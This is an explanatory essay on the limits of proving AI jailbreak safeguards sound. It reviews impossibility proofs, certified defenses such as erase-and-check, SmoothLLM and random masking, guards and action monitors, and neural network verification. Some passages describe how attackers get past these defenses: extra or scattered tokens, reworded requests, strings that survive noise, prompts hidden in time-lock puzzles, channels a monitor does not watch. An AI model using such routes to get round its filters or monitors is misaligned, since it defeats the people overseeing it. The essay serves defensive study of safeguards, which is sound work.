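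The allowed inputs had one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six, which makes 335,922 inputs. Lee and colleagues tried all of them on another model with the same design and found 42 failures, about one in 8,000. Every failing input had a symbol that occurred six or seven times. The researchers then added training examples with larger counts and trained five new models, all of which got every input right. This proves that those five models make no errors on inputs of up to seven symbols, but it doesn't guarantee that they handle eight correctly.

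An automated solver had found the failure on seven 4s. The solver treats the program and the task's rules as logical constraints and searches for an input on which the program breaks those rules. Lee and colleagues accepted such a failure only after running the program on the input. They note that verification is so demanding that they can check correctness only on small sets of inputs.

Other proofs cover far more prompts than anyone could try. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, present an algorithm that can prove that adding any text, up to a set number of tokens, to the end of a fixed text doesn't change the model's output. If one run shows that the output on the fixed text is harmless, the proof rules out a jailbreak in every prompt that consists of the fixed text and an addition within the limit. The algorithm's running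 time grows roughly with the cube of the permitted addition's length, although the number of possible additions grows exponentially. The researchers tested it on a single-layer transformer.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked with models up to the size of GPT-2, but had to change the model to reach that size. Somani began with a model of about 8,000 parameters and two tasks with 128 inputs each. One task was to choose the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one. With so few inputs, Somani could check the model's answers by trying them all. Somani used a solver for further claims, such as that small changes to the model's internal numbers would not change its choice.

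For the larger model, Somani removed the normalization steps, replaced some attention heads with short programs, and adjusted how the rest of the model used the programs' results. A small part of this rebuilt model then passed every check on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, but the solver found a counterexample outside the list. The checks concern only which of two quotation marks scores higher, and the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas the software that runs a model rounds its numbers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods for proving things about networks currently work on small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers.

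### What limits the input of a deployed system

A context window limits how much a model can read in one call, but a deployed system may call the model many times and store information between calls. OpenAI called its document a model card rather than a system card because other developers will build the models into many different systems.

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the application has to drop or shorten earlier messages. If each reply depends only on what is in the window, and the harm test judges one reply at a time, then testing every possible window would cover conversations of any length. This test might be too strict, because some failing windows could contain earlier replies that the model would never give.

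The same test would miss harm that builds up over several replies, each harmless on its own. To catch this, the test has to cover the whole conversation, which has no maximum length unless the application sets one.

Many systems also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. These documents count toward the length limit, but the user doesn't write them. Vassilev warns that a confusing mixture of retrieved documents can change whether a guardrail blocks a request. A tester who tries everything a user could type with today's documents in place has proved nothing about how the system behaves after someone adds a new document. A claim that no jailbreak exists has to specify a fixed collection of documents or cover every document that could appear.

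Tools raise further difficulties. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a web browser, a Python environment and any functions a developer defines. A web page can change after the test, so the same prompt may later lead to a different output. Code needs a time limit to guarantee that every run stops. The Python environment also keeps its data between calls, so earlier actions can affect later ones without passing through the context window.

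Persistent memory can bring back undecidability even if every message is short. A system could count the messages it receives and respond to the nth message as Sₚ responds to a prompt of n tokens. Even if every message is the single word "hi", the system always replies, but it eventually fails if and only if P halts. If the count can grow without limit, no method can confirm every true claim that such a system never fails.

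Any real memory has a limited size, which makes the question decidable again. A memory of m bits has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If nothing else carries over between messages, and each message and state determine the reply and the next state, the tester can try every message from the initial state and note which new states the system reaches. The tester then repeats this from each new state until no more turn up.

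If the system has m bits of memory, the shortest failing session has at most 2ᵐ messages. In any longer session, the system would be in the same state before two different messages, so we could cut out the part of the session between those two points and still get the same failure. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and the tester may need to try every prompt in each of them.

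Testers often start each attempt in a new session with an empty memory, so they test only the system's initial state. A system that counts messages and fails only on the 1,000th would pass every one of these tests, even if the testers tried every possible prompt.

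## How to check a published proof that AI safeguards must fail

Whether anyone can guarantee that a system has no jailbreak depends on details such as its memory, its rounding and the cap on its input. Published impossibility proofs often settle these details in a definition or an assumption, and press reports tend to leave them out. Three questions help a reader find them:

- Which systems does the proof cover? If no method works for all programs, a proof about one particular program may still exist.
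- Which inputs does it cover? A result about prompts of every length may not hold under a cap.
- Is the statement that the proof shows to be undecidable or unprovable the same as the claim that the safeguard works?

Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) asks similar questions about a theorem on a gatekeeper that reads an AI system's programs before they run. The theorem applies in full only if the programs can perform any computation with no time limit, the rule concerns what the programs do rather than how they are written, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check.

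### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, ask whether anyone could check in advance that a machine far more intelligent than humans will do no harm. Their *harming problem* is to decide, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. They prove this undecidable with much the same reduction from halting as the one for programs that delete files. Their program, HaltHarm, takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and does something harmful if T halts.

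The proof is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can often predict what a particular program will do, especially if they wrote it to be predictable.

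Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. The undecidability then applies to a single machine whose input varies. They consider the assumption unavoidable if the machine is to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that engineers could build even a very capable AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

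Even with the assumption, the theorem does not answer the tester's question of whether a failing input exists. HaltHarm clearly has one, since any machine T that halts at once is a failing input, yet no algorithm can sort all of HaltHarm's inputs into harmful and harmless ones.

The paper also defines "contained" strictly. A control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise, so never letting it act wouldn't count as containment, even though that would prevent all the harm. Alfonseca and colleagues add that in practice a checker will have at least a small error rate, but this is true only of a checker that must always answer. One that approves a program only when it has a proof, and otherwise declines to answer, need not make any errors.

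The press release was headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, although its text correctly explained that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. CSER worried that people who believed the popular summaries would see no point in funding formal verification, the field that proves programs correct.

### Filters that judge meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider filters that judge a chatbot's text by its meaning. A developer may want such a filter to block any program the chatbot writes that would work as malware. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly by their behavior. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can determine for every text whether it is permissible. They acknowledge that real inputs, outputs and memories are limited, so the result "does not technically apply"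 in practice.

This theorem concerns a harm test applied to every possible program text, including many that a given chatbot would never write, so it doesn't show that any particular system has a failing input. Glukhov and colleagues note that attackers may be unable to find or use the cases that a filter can't verify, and that insisting on verification may be too cautious.

A second theorem covers outputs of limited length and uses a different definition of harm. It counts a text as harmful if the text encodes a harmful one and the reader knows the code. If the filter must account for every code the reader might know, any text could stand for any other, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing. The argument is valid, but the conclusion depends on making the filter responsible for every code that anyone might know. The theorem does not apply to a harm test based only on the text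 itself.

### The most powerful model that can be jailbroken

Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue that some language models have no accurate jailbreak classifier. They label the paper a work in progress. The proof is short:

1. Take the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, measuring power by accuracy and alignment.
2. Suppose that this model has an accurate jailbreak classifier.
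3. Combine the two, so that the system gives a safe reply whenever the classifier detects a jailbreak.
4. The combined system is more powerful than the original model, which contradicts step 1.

Nothing in the proof shows that a most powerful jailbreakable model exists. We could argue in the same way that if n is the largest whole number, then n + 1 is larger, which is a contradiction. This proves that there is no largest whole number, not that adding 1 is impossible.

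If such a model exists and the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combined system, so it isn't a more powerful *jailbreakable* model and there is no contradiction. The original model must have exactly one failing prompt, because if it had two, blocking one would produce a better model that could still be jailbroken. A filter that recognizes that one prompt is therefore a perfect classifier for the original model.

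Rao and colleagues also claim that a weaker model can never detect all the jailbreaks of a stronger one. They call a model stronger if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. But a model that is better only at chess would then count as stronger, even though the weaker model is just as good at detecting jailbreaks.

In the experiment, three models each responded to three jailbreaks translated into Tamil, and each model then judged all nine responses. GPT-4o, the strongest, was right about all six responses from the other two models but only one of its own three. Tamil-Llama was right about two of the nine, and Llama-2, which barely understood Tamil, was right about none. A judge plausibly misses jailbreaks in a language it can't read, but nine responses can't establish that weaker models always miss some.

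### Does a guarantee of halting help?

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They recommend building only systems that are guaranteed to halt. Their example is a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on an input of exactly L bits. A tester can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output, so whether the network is aligned is "decidable, though intractable".

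This is exhaustive search, and it works because the network always halts *and* its inputs have a fixed length. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), claims that guaranteeing halting also makes other properties decidable. The systems Sₚ are counterexamples, because they always halt but it is still undecidable whether they have a failing input.

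A fixed limit on the number of steps would be enough. A system that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million tokens of its prompt, which leaves finitely many cases to check. Sₚ has no such limit because a longer prompt gives it more steps. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter to agents that ends the run after a set number of steps, because an agent that keeps calling a chatbot in a loop can run forever even if the chatbot always stops.

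Pérez-Acle shows how much time checking can take under such a limit. A checker that must decide, without ever making a mistake, whether a program does something forbidden in its first T steps will need nearly T steps itself on some programs. This is because a program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers much sooner than T, the program has enough steps left to make that answer wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, with T ranging from 8 to 1,024. The checker that ran each program for all T steps was always right, and the seven quicker ones were wrong every time.

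Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% did the forbidden thing. Running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of these. Random programs are weak evidence of what an attacker might write, but they suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody constructs them deliberately.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita argues against Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt doesn't solve the problem. The argument relies on a theorem about *finite structures* that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them, such as a group of people and the relation "is taller than". Some sentences are true in every finite structure but not in every infinite one. For example, any finite group of people who all have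 different heights includes a tallest person, but there is no largest whole number.

Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, if the sentences may use at least one relation between pairs of objects. First-order logic lets us make statements about "all objects" and "some object". For each Turing machine M, we can write a first-order sentence meaning "this structure is a complete record of M running until it halts". This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A program that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would let us list all the machines that never halt, which is impossible.

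Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them, but concedes that exhaustive search can determine whether any fixed finite structure is safe. The conclusion therefore doesn't refute Melo and colleagues' result about inputs of fixed length. The difference between the two results is the same as the difference between capped and uncapped prompts for Sₚ.

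The remaining disagreement is about which guarantee people need. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI system that rewrites itself could end up in any finite configuration, so the guarantee must cover them all. But a system with fixed memory has finitely many possible states, even if it rewrites itself. Only a guarantee that also covers every future hardware upgrade must cover systems of unlimited size. Even then, the guarantee is easy to prove for some systems, such as a program that always replaces its output with the word "no".

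Gumbau Mezquita also objects that checking a single finite structure can take an impractical amount of computation. Melo and colleagues agree, since they call their own exhaustive check intractable.

### Vassilev's use of Gödel and Chaitin

In May 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US government's standards institute. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy", where a policy is a set of rules that blocks some prompts and allows others.

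The theorem involves a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only valid proofs of true statements. Vassilev proves that for every checker, there is a true statement about the prompts that the policy blocks for which the checker accepts no proof. One example that Vassilev gives of a statement about these prompts is "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable". If a true statement of that kind had no proof, defenders would have reason to worry. But the proof uses a different statement:

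*Every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits.*

This is about how briefly a program can describe x. A very short program can print a million a's, but most strings of a million letters have no description much shorter than themselves. In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any given proof system can establish such statements only up to some limit on n. Vassilev's proof applies this to blocked prompts:

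1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that it also blocks.
2. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one string. So for infinitely many blocked prompts x, no program that short outputs x.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. If it finds a valid proof that some x has no program of at most n bits, it prints that x and stops.
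4. The number n takes only about log₂ n bits to write, and the rest of the search program has a fixed length. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that provably has no program of at most a million bits. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and none of these true statements has a proof that the checker accepts.

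This is a valid application of Chaitin's theorem, but it doesn't show that some prompt evades the policy. The proof takes x only from the prompts that the policy blocks, so we already know x does not get through. Nobody can prove that x has no short description, but that doesn't help an attacker.

A policy that blocks every prompt is a simple test of the inference. No prompt evades this policy, yet the theorem holds for it, because the policy blocks infinitely many prompts and some truths about their shortest descriptions are unprovable.

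Such a policy would make the system useless, but a useful system can have the same property. Suppose a museum's chatbot accepts exactly 100 questions, answers each with fixed text that staff have read, and blocks everything else. It also blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet it has no jailbreak, even if the model behind it can produce detailed information about explosives.

Vassilev also argues, less formally, that a finite set of rules can't cope with the limitless ambiguity of language. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, so there is good reason to expect mistakes from a filter that tries to judge intent. But a finite rule can still cover infinitely many prompts, as the museum's rule does, so a finite set of rules doesn't necessarily leave a gap.

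Pérez-Acle proves a result in Chaitin's style that does concern safety. Any checker that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve at least one safe program that is not much longer than the checker. Pérez-Acle constructed such a program for each of four simple checkers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker. The unapproved program is *safe*, so the result is about missing certificates, not attacks that get through.

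### The version for a limited context window

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, whose context windows are finite. The policy then blocks only finitely many prompts, and step 2 can fail. A program can contain x and print it, so if the window holds w bits, every x that fits has a program at most slightly longer than w bits. For any n above that length, the statement about x is false for every blocked prompt. The theorem is supposed to provide a *true* statement that has no proof, but Vassilev treats it as satisfied in this case because a false statement has no proof.

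For smaller n, the argument can work for some checkers but not for all. With finitely many blocked prompts, a checker could contain a correct table of which ones have no program of at most n bits. The search program has to include the checker, so it would be too long to produce the contradiction. Compiling the table might be impossible in practice, but the theorem is meant to hold for any checker.

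Even where the finite version holds, it is compatible with exhaustive search. Proving that no short program prints x requires showing that certain programs that are still running will never print it, which can be as hard as the halting problem. A tester can prove that no prompt in the window is a jailbreak by running the system on every prompt and applying a harm test to each output, because the system always stops and the test always returns a result. So a tester could prove that a system has no jailbreak even if nobody can ever establish the shortest description of one of the prompts it blocks.

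A lack of computing resources rules out exhaustive search in practice, and would do so even if every true statement had a proof.

### How the press reported it, and what to do

In a news release on June 9, 2026, NIST presented the result as a proof that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. The news site Help Net Security ran the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. Neither account mentions the statement about program lengths. A Royal Australian Air Force learning page also says the proof "shows" NIST's conclusion. Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences* is more careful, despite its headline, and says the study "suggests" that conclusion.

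CSER replied to Alfonseca and colleagues within two months of publication. Vassilev's proof seems to have had no published rebuttal as of early December 2026. The lack of a rebuttal isn't evidence that the proof is right, since readers can see the problem in the definition of x in the paper's appendix.

The practical advice is still good for any general-purpose chatbot, because testers keep finding jailbreaks and nobody has proved that none remain. NIST's release recommends that organizations keep red teams searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against what those teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

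None of this requires a theorem that every system has a jailbreak, and the advice would be excessive for some systems. The museum's staff, for example, would need to recheck their chatbot only when somebody changes the questions, the answers or the software that matches them.

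## Certificates that can be had by narrowing the claim or the system

The museum's chatbot has no jailbreak because the staff decided in advance everything it could say. Few developers would accept that restriction. There are less drastic ways to get a proof, though they also involve tradeoffs. A developer can change the system, for instance by adding a guard, a program that blocks or passes each output before it takes effect. A tester can also make a narrower claim, for instance that nobody can turn one particular refused request into a jailbreak by adding up to 20 tokens to it.

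### What a perfect guard requires

Amer and colleagues call a guard *sound* if it blocks every harmful output, and *exact* if it also passes every harmless one. If a guard is sound, the model and guard together have no failing input, whatever the model does. A sound guard is easy to build, because it can simply block everything, but it is harder to let the harmless outputs through as well.

Suppose a model always stops and, given the right prompt and seed, can produce any text. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact guard for this model exists if and only if the harm test is decidable.

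If the harm test is decidable, the guard can simply run it on each output. Conversely, suppose somebody has an exact guard. Then we can decide whether any text w is harmful:

1. Run the model on one pair of prompt and seed after another until it outputs w. The search ends because the model can produce every text.
2. Give the guard w, together with the prompt that produced it.
3. If the guard blocks w, then w is harmful. If the guard passes w, then w is harmless.

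We need the search in step 1 because a guard may also take the prompt as input, and an exact guard only has to be correct on outputs the model can give to that prompt.

If the harm test is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many texts, we could correct it with a table of the right answers for those texts, and the corrected guard would decide the harm test. A sound guard never passes a harmful output, so all its mistakes are harmless outputs that it blocks. For example, whether a program would delete the user's files is undecidable, so a guard that stops every program that would delete them must also stop infinitely many harmless programs.

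These mistakes can still be rare. Amer and colleagues point out that for any model, some finite set of texts accounts for more than 99% of its outputs. A guard that passes the harmless texts in that set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a harmless output less than 1% of the time. But somebody first has to sort the set into harmless and harmful texts. No algorithm can do that for every finite set, because a set may consist of a single text and no algorithm can classify every text correctly. For a chatbot that writes long answers, the set would also be far too large to read, because it hardly ever repeats an answer.

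The theorem doesn't cover chatbots that limit the length of their replies. An exact guard always exists for such a chatbot, although it may be hard to find. If a harm test forbids infinitely many outputs, no algorithm can take the code of an arbitrary guard and always determine correctly whether the guard is sound. A developer who wants a proof does best to choose a guard simple enough for people to prove sound.

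### Approving every reply in advance

An *allow-list* is a guard of this kind that passes only texts somebody has already read and approved. Suppose a railway company writes 500 replies. Users can type anything, the model picks a number from 1 to 500, and an ordinary program sends the reply with that number. To prove that the system never sends a harmful reply, the staff must read the 500 replies and a few lines of code. They don't need to know anything about the model. Even if a user controls which number the model picks, the worst result is the wrong reply from the list.

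The system can't write anything new, and writing new text is most of what people want from a language model. The proof also assumes that the harm test depends only on the reply. "Yes" looks harmless on a list, but it could be a deadly answer to "Is it safe to cross the tracks here?" The staff should therefore approve only replies that would be harmless as answers to any question.

Harm can also build up over several replies. If a manipulated model can choose freely between just two replies, it can spell out any text in binary over a long enough conversation. Amer and colleagues exclude harm from combining several permitted outputs from their analysis.

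### Stopping actions instead of judging text

Some AI systems run programs, send messages or make payments. A *monitor* checks each action before it happens and can stop the system. If the developer can list the harmful actions, an exact monitor is easy to build, because it only has to stop the system when the next action is on the list.

The monitor prevents every listed action and never stops a program that takes none of them. No guard that reads programs in advance can do this for all programs, because it would have to predict what they will do. The monitor doesn't need to predict, because it acts only when a program attempts a listed action. Amer and colleagues conclude that where exact enforcement matters, it may be better to control an agent's actions than to judge the text that requests them.

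The proof assumes that the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. It fails if a program can reach the files through a connection that the monitor doesn't watch. Amer and colleagues treat research on how programs leak information out of sealed environments as a reason to check this assumption for each system. The proof also covers only the listed actions. If the list includes deleting a file but not overwriting it with zeros, a program can destroy the file without breaking the rule.

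A monitor is no better than a guard when the harm is in a message's content. Sending an email is an ordinary action, so the monitor would have to judge the text before the email is sent. If it could judge every text correctly, it would decide the harm test.

### Erasing what an attacker may have added

A tester who can't prove anything about all prompts may still be able to prove something about the prompts near a known one. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, did this for attacks that add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their method, *erase-and-check*, runs the filter on the full prompt and on many versions with some tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

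Suppose the filter flags the three-token request A B C, and an attacker adds two tokens, x and y, at the end. With a limit of d = 2 erased tokens, the method checks three texts:

- A B C x y
- A B C x
- A B C

The filter flags the last one, so the method blocks the prompt. This holds for any x and y, so one fact about the filter covers every addition of up to two tokens. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that fact covers about 10¹⁰⁶ prompts for each request the filter flags.

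If the attacker may put the tokens elsewhere, the method must try more deletions. It erases each block of one or two neighboring tokens in turn if the added tokens are adjacent, as in A x y B C, but every possible set of one or two tokens, adjacent or not, if they can be separated, as in A x B y C. The table gives the number of texts to check, including the full prompt.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | 5-token prompt, d = 2 | 100-token prompt, d = 20 |
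|---|---|---|
| At the end | 3 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 10 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | 16 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to d if the attacker can add tokens only at the end, to nd if the attacker can insert one block anywhere, and roughly to nᵈ if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt. If the attacker can insert k separate blocks, the number grows like (nd)ᵏ.

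Kumar and colleagues can calculate how many requests the guarantee covers without running any attacks, by counting how many unaltered harmful requests the filter flags. On their test set, the language model Llama 2 flagged 92%, and DistilBERT, a small classifier they had trained for the task, flagged 100%. These figures hold for every attack within the limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The filter may do worse on harmful requests outside the test set.

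But the method also blocks more harmless prompts, because it rejects a prompt if the filter flags any shortened version. For example, a filter might flag the harmless question "How do I kill a process in Linux?" once the last few words are erased. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to reduce this problem. When they erased up to 20 tokens from the end, the method still passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

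An attacker can get outside the guarantee by adding more than d tokens, or by rewording the request, because then no deletion brings back the original. The guarantee also doesn't cover requests that the filter misses in their plain form.

### Betting that attacks are fragile

Some automatically generated jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking characters to a request, and they often stop working if a few of the characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on this weakness. In tests on two language models, randomly changing 10% of the characters could cut an attack's success rate to below 1%.

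SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which replies are jailbreaks, and the system returns a reply that matches the majority verdict.

Robey and colleagues calculate how often this works by assuming that an attack is *k-unstable*, which means that it fails exactly when at least k characters of the added string have changed. Let α be the chance that the model's reply to one altered copy is harmless. With N copies, the chance that at least half the replies are harmless, so that the system returns a harmless one, is the sum of

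C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N. Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it doesn't hold, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. For one type of attack on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k changes to the curve 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that after at least k changes, the attack still works with probability at most ε.

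In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, the attacker wrote 100 of them, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random. On average, 10 of the changes fall in the attacker's part, and the chance that at least 6 do is about 97.8%. So α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.929. They suggest 10 copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack, but by their formula, 3 copies give 98.6% and 10 give more than 99.99%.

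These percentages are only as reliable as the value of ε, which comes from attacks the researchers tried on two 7-billion-parameter models. Also, ε is defined for a single attack string, but the curve is an average over many. Suppose one string in 20 survived every change and the other 19 never did. The average success rate would be 5%, but the vote would never stop the surviving string, however many copies the system made.

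Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. An attacker who does could look for strings that survive random changes, or write the jailbreak in ordinary language, which usually still makes sense with a few typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR, a more robust attack, needs a higher k for the same ε. Their guarantee doesn't cover attacks that aren't fragile in the way they assume.

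### Hiding part of the message

A certificate is also possible without any assumption about how fragile attacks are. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random part of the user's message from the model and record whether it refuses. They repeat this 100,000 times and use the majority result. They also train the model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to handle messages with missing words.

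Suppose a message has 20 tokens and each sample gives the model 6 of them. If an attacker replaces one token, 70% of the samples don't include it, so the model's input in those samples is unchanged. If the model refused the original message in 95% of samples, the replacement can lower that rate by at most 30 percentage points, so a majority of at least 65% still end in refusal.

If the attacker replaces two tokens, only 48% (14/20 × 13/19) of samples include neither. Refusals could then fall to 43%, and the attacker might win the vote. The *certified radius*, the largest number of replacements that provably can't change the result, is therefore 1.

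In general, let ρ be the share of samples that include none of the replaced tokens. The refusal share can fall, and the compliance share can rise, by at most 1 − ρ, so refusals remain the majority if they lead by more than 2(1 − ρ). Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem gives the required lead as 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1.

With the smaller number, the theorem is false. One counterexample is a model that always complies when a request contains a particular trigger word and refuses otherwise. If each sample contains 70% of the message, then 70% of the samples include the trigger, and replacing a single word changes the result. Under the theorem, this case would wrongly count as safe.

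Cheng and colleagues report certified radii much larger than their proof supports. The table shows their results for one type of attack and the largest radius that the proof's condition allows.

| Share of message shown | Accuracy on harmless tasks | Reported average radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.1% | 14.6 tokens | 0 |
| 50% | 86.5% | 18.4 tokens | 0 |
| 30% | 68.2% | 22.5 tokens | 1 |

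The reported radii at 70% and 50% are too large even for the mistaken theorem. With 100,000 samples and the 99.9% confidence level that Cheng and colleagues use, the theorem could give a radius of at most 7 tokens at 70% and 13 at 50%.

The defense may still work well against known attacks. With 70% of the message shown, the success rate of one attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this test result doesn't rule out other attacks.

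A correct certificate of this kind would make the model much less accurate. For a radius of six tokens, the model could be given only about 10% of the message. At that setting, it scored 34% on a general knowledge test, compared with 68% when it was given 90% of the message. The proof covers only token replacements within the radius, so it does not apply to an attacker who inserts or deletes a word or rewrites the whole message.

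### Proving a property for a region of inputs

The certificates for altered prompts treat the model or filter as a black box. Neural network verification instead uses the network's weights. Researchers give a solver the network, a region of inputs, and a condition that every output must meet. The solver tries to prove that the condition holds for the whole region or to find an input that violates it.

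A very small network shows how this works. Its input x can be any number from −1 to 1. It has two internal units, a and b, and an output y:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- y = a + b

Suppose an output above 1.5 counts as a failure. There are infinitely many inputs, so a tester can't try them all. A solver can calculate that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound doesn't show whether y can exceed 1.5, because it allows for a and b both being 1, which never happens.

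The solver then splits the region in two. If x is between 0 and 1, b is 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, a is 0, and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove that no input gives an output above 1.5.

Large networks have many such units, and the number of cases can double with each one the solver splits. Good solvers avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter bounds. They track how each unit depends on the input, which in this example would show that a and b can't both be large.

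*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how far this can go. Many of the claims in the competition concern images. A typical one is that the network's answer for a given image stays the same as long as no color value changes by more than 1/255 of the full range. The table gives three results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

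| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

How hard a claim is to verify depends on more than the size of the network. VGG16 is by far the largest of the three, but some of the claims about it allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are much harder to verify for their size. To keep them manageable, the task used transformers with only two or three layers and replaced layer normalization with something simpler. It also left out most images with known failures and those that were easy to verify. The solver had 100 seconds for each claim. For comparison, the larger gpt-oss model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token.

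The sentence classifiers are the closest thing in the competition to a jailbreak filter. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are the classifier's input. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and found the smallest box containing the resulting points. The solver then tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

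A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but another rewording of the same sentence may fall outside the box. The solver may also refute a claim with a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence. The proof takes the language model's 30 numbers as given, so it doesn't establish anything about the language model.

Solvers can also be wrong. One task consisted of 50 false claims whose counterexamples were hard to find. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools reported proving 12 and 18 of the claims.

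A tool called SobolBox did worse. It tests a network at well-spread sample points, refines the worst ones, and can declare a claim proved if it finds no failure. In the main part of the competition, 437 of its 1,494 answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample when the organizers allowed for rounding errors in checking counterexamples. Without that allowance, the number was 55. Some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware and failed on another because of rounding.

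In the long term, Kaulen and colleagues want solvers to produce a proof for every claim they confirm. A separate program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the solver.

### When every fast filter fails

If a chatbot always stops and the harm test is decidable, an exact prompt filter exists. It runs the chatbot on the prompt in private, with every possible seed if the output is random, and blocks the prompt if any output is harmful. But this takes at least as much computation as answering the prompt, and companies want filters that are much smaller and faster than the model.

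Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that for some models no such filter works. They assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. In a design from 1996, the solver must square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Whoever sets the puzzle knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, but nobody has found a shortcut that works without knowing them.

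Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves such puzzles, together with harmful prompts that hide their instructions in one. A filter with much less time than the model can't tell these prompts from ordinary ones, so it must either let the harmful prompts through or block ordinary ones too.

The theorem shows that some models have no fast filter, but these models were designed for the proof, so a fast filter may still work for a particular chatbot. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body often can't see how a model works inside, so its filter would have to work for every model. The theorem also applies only to filters that pass a wide variety of ordinary prompts, so it doesn't rule out the museum's fast filter, which blocks almost everything.

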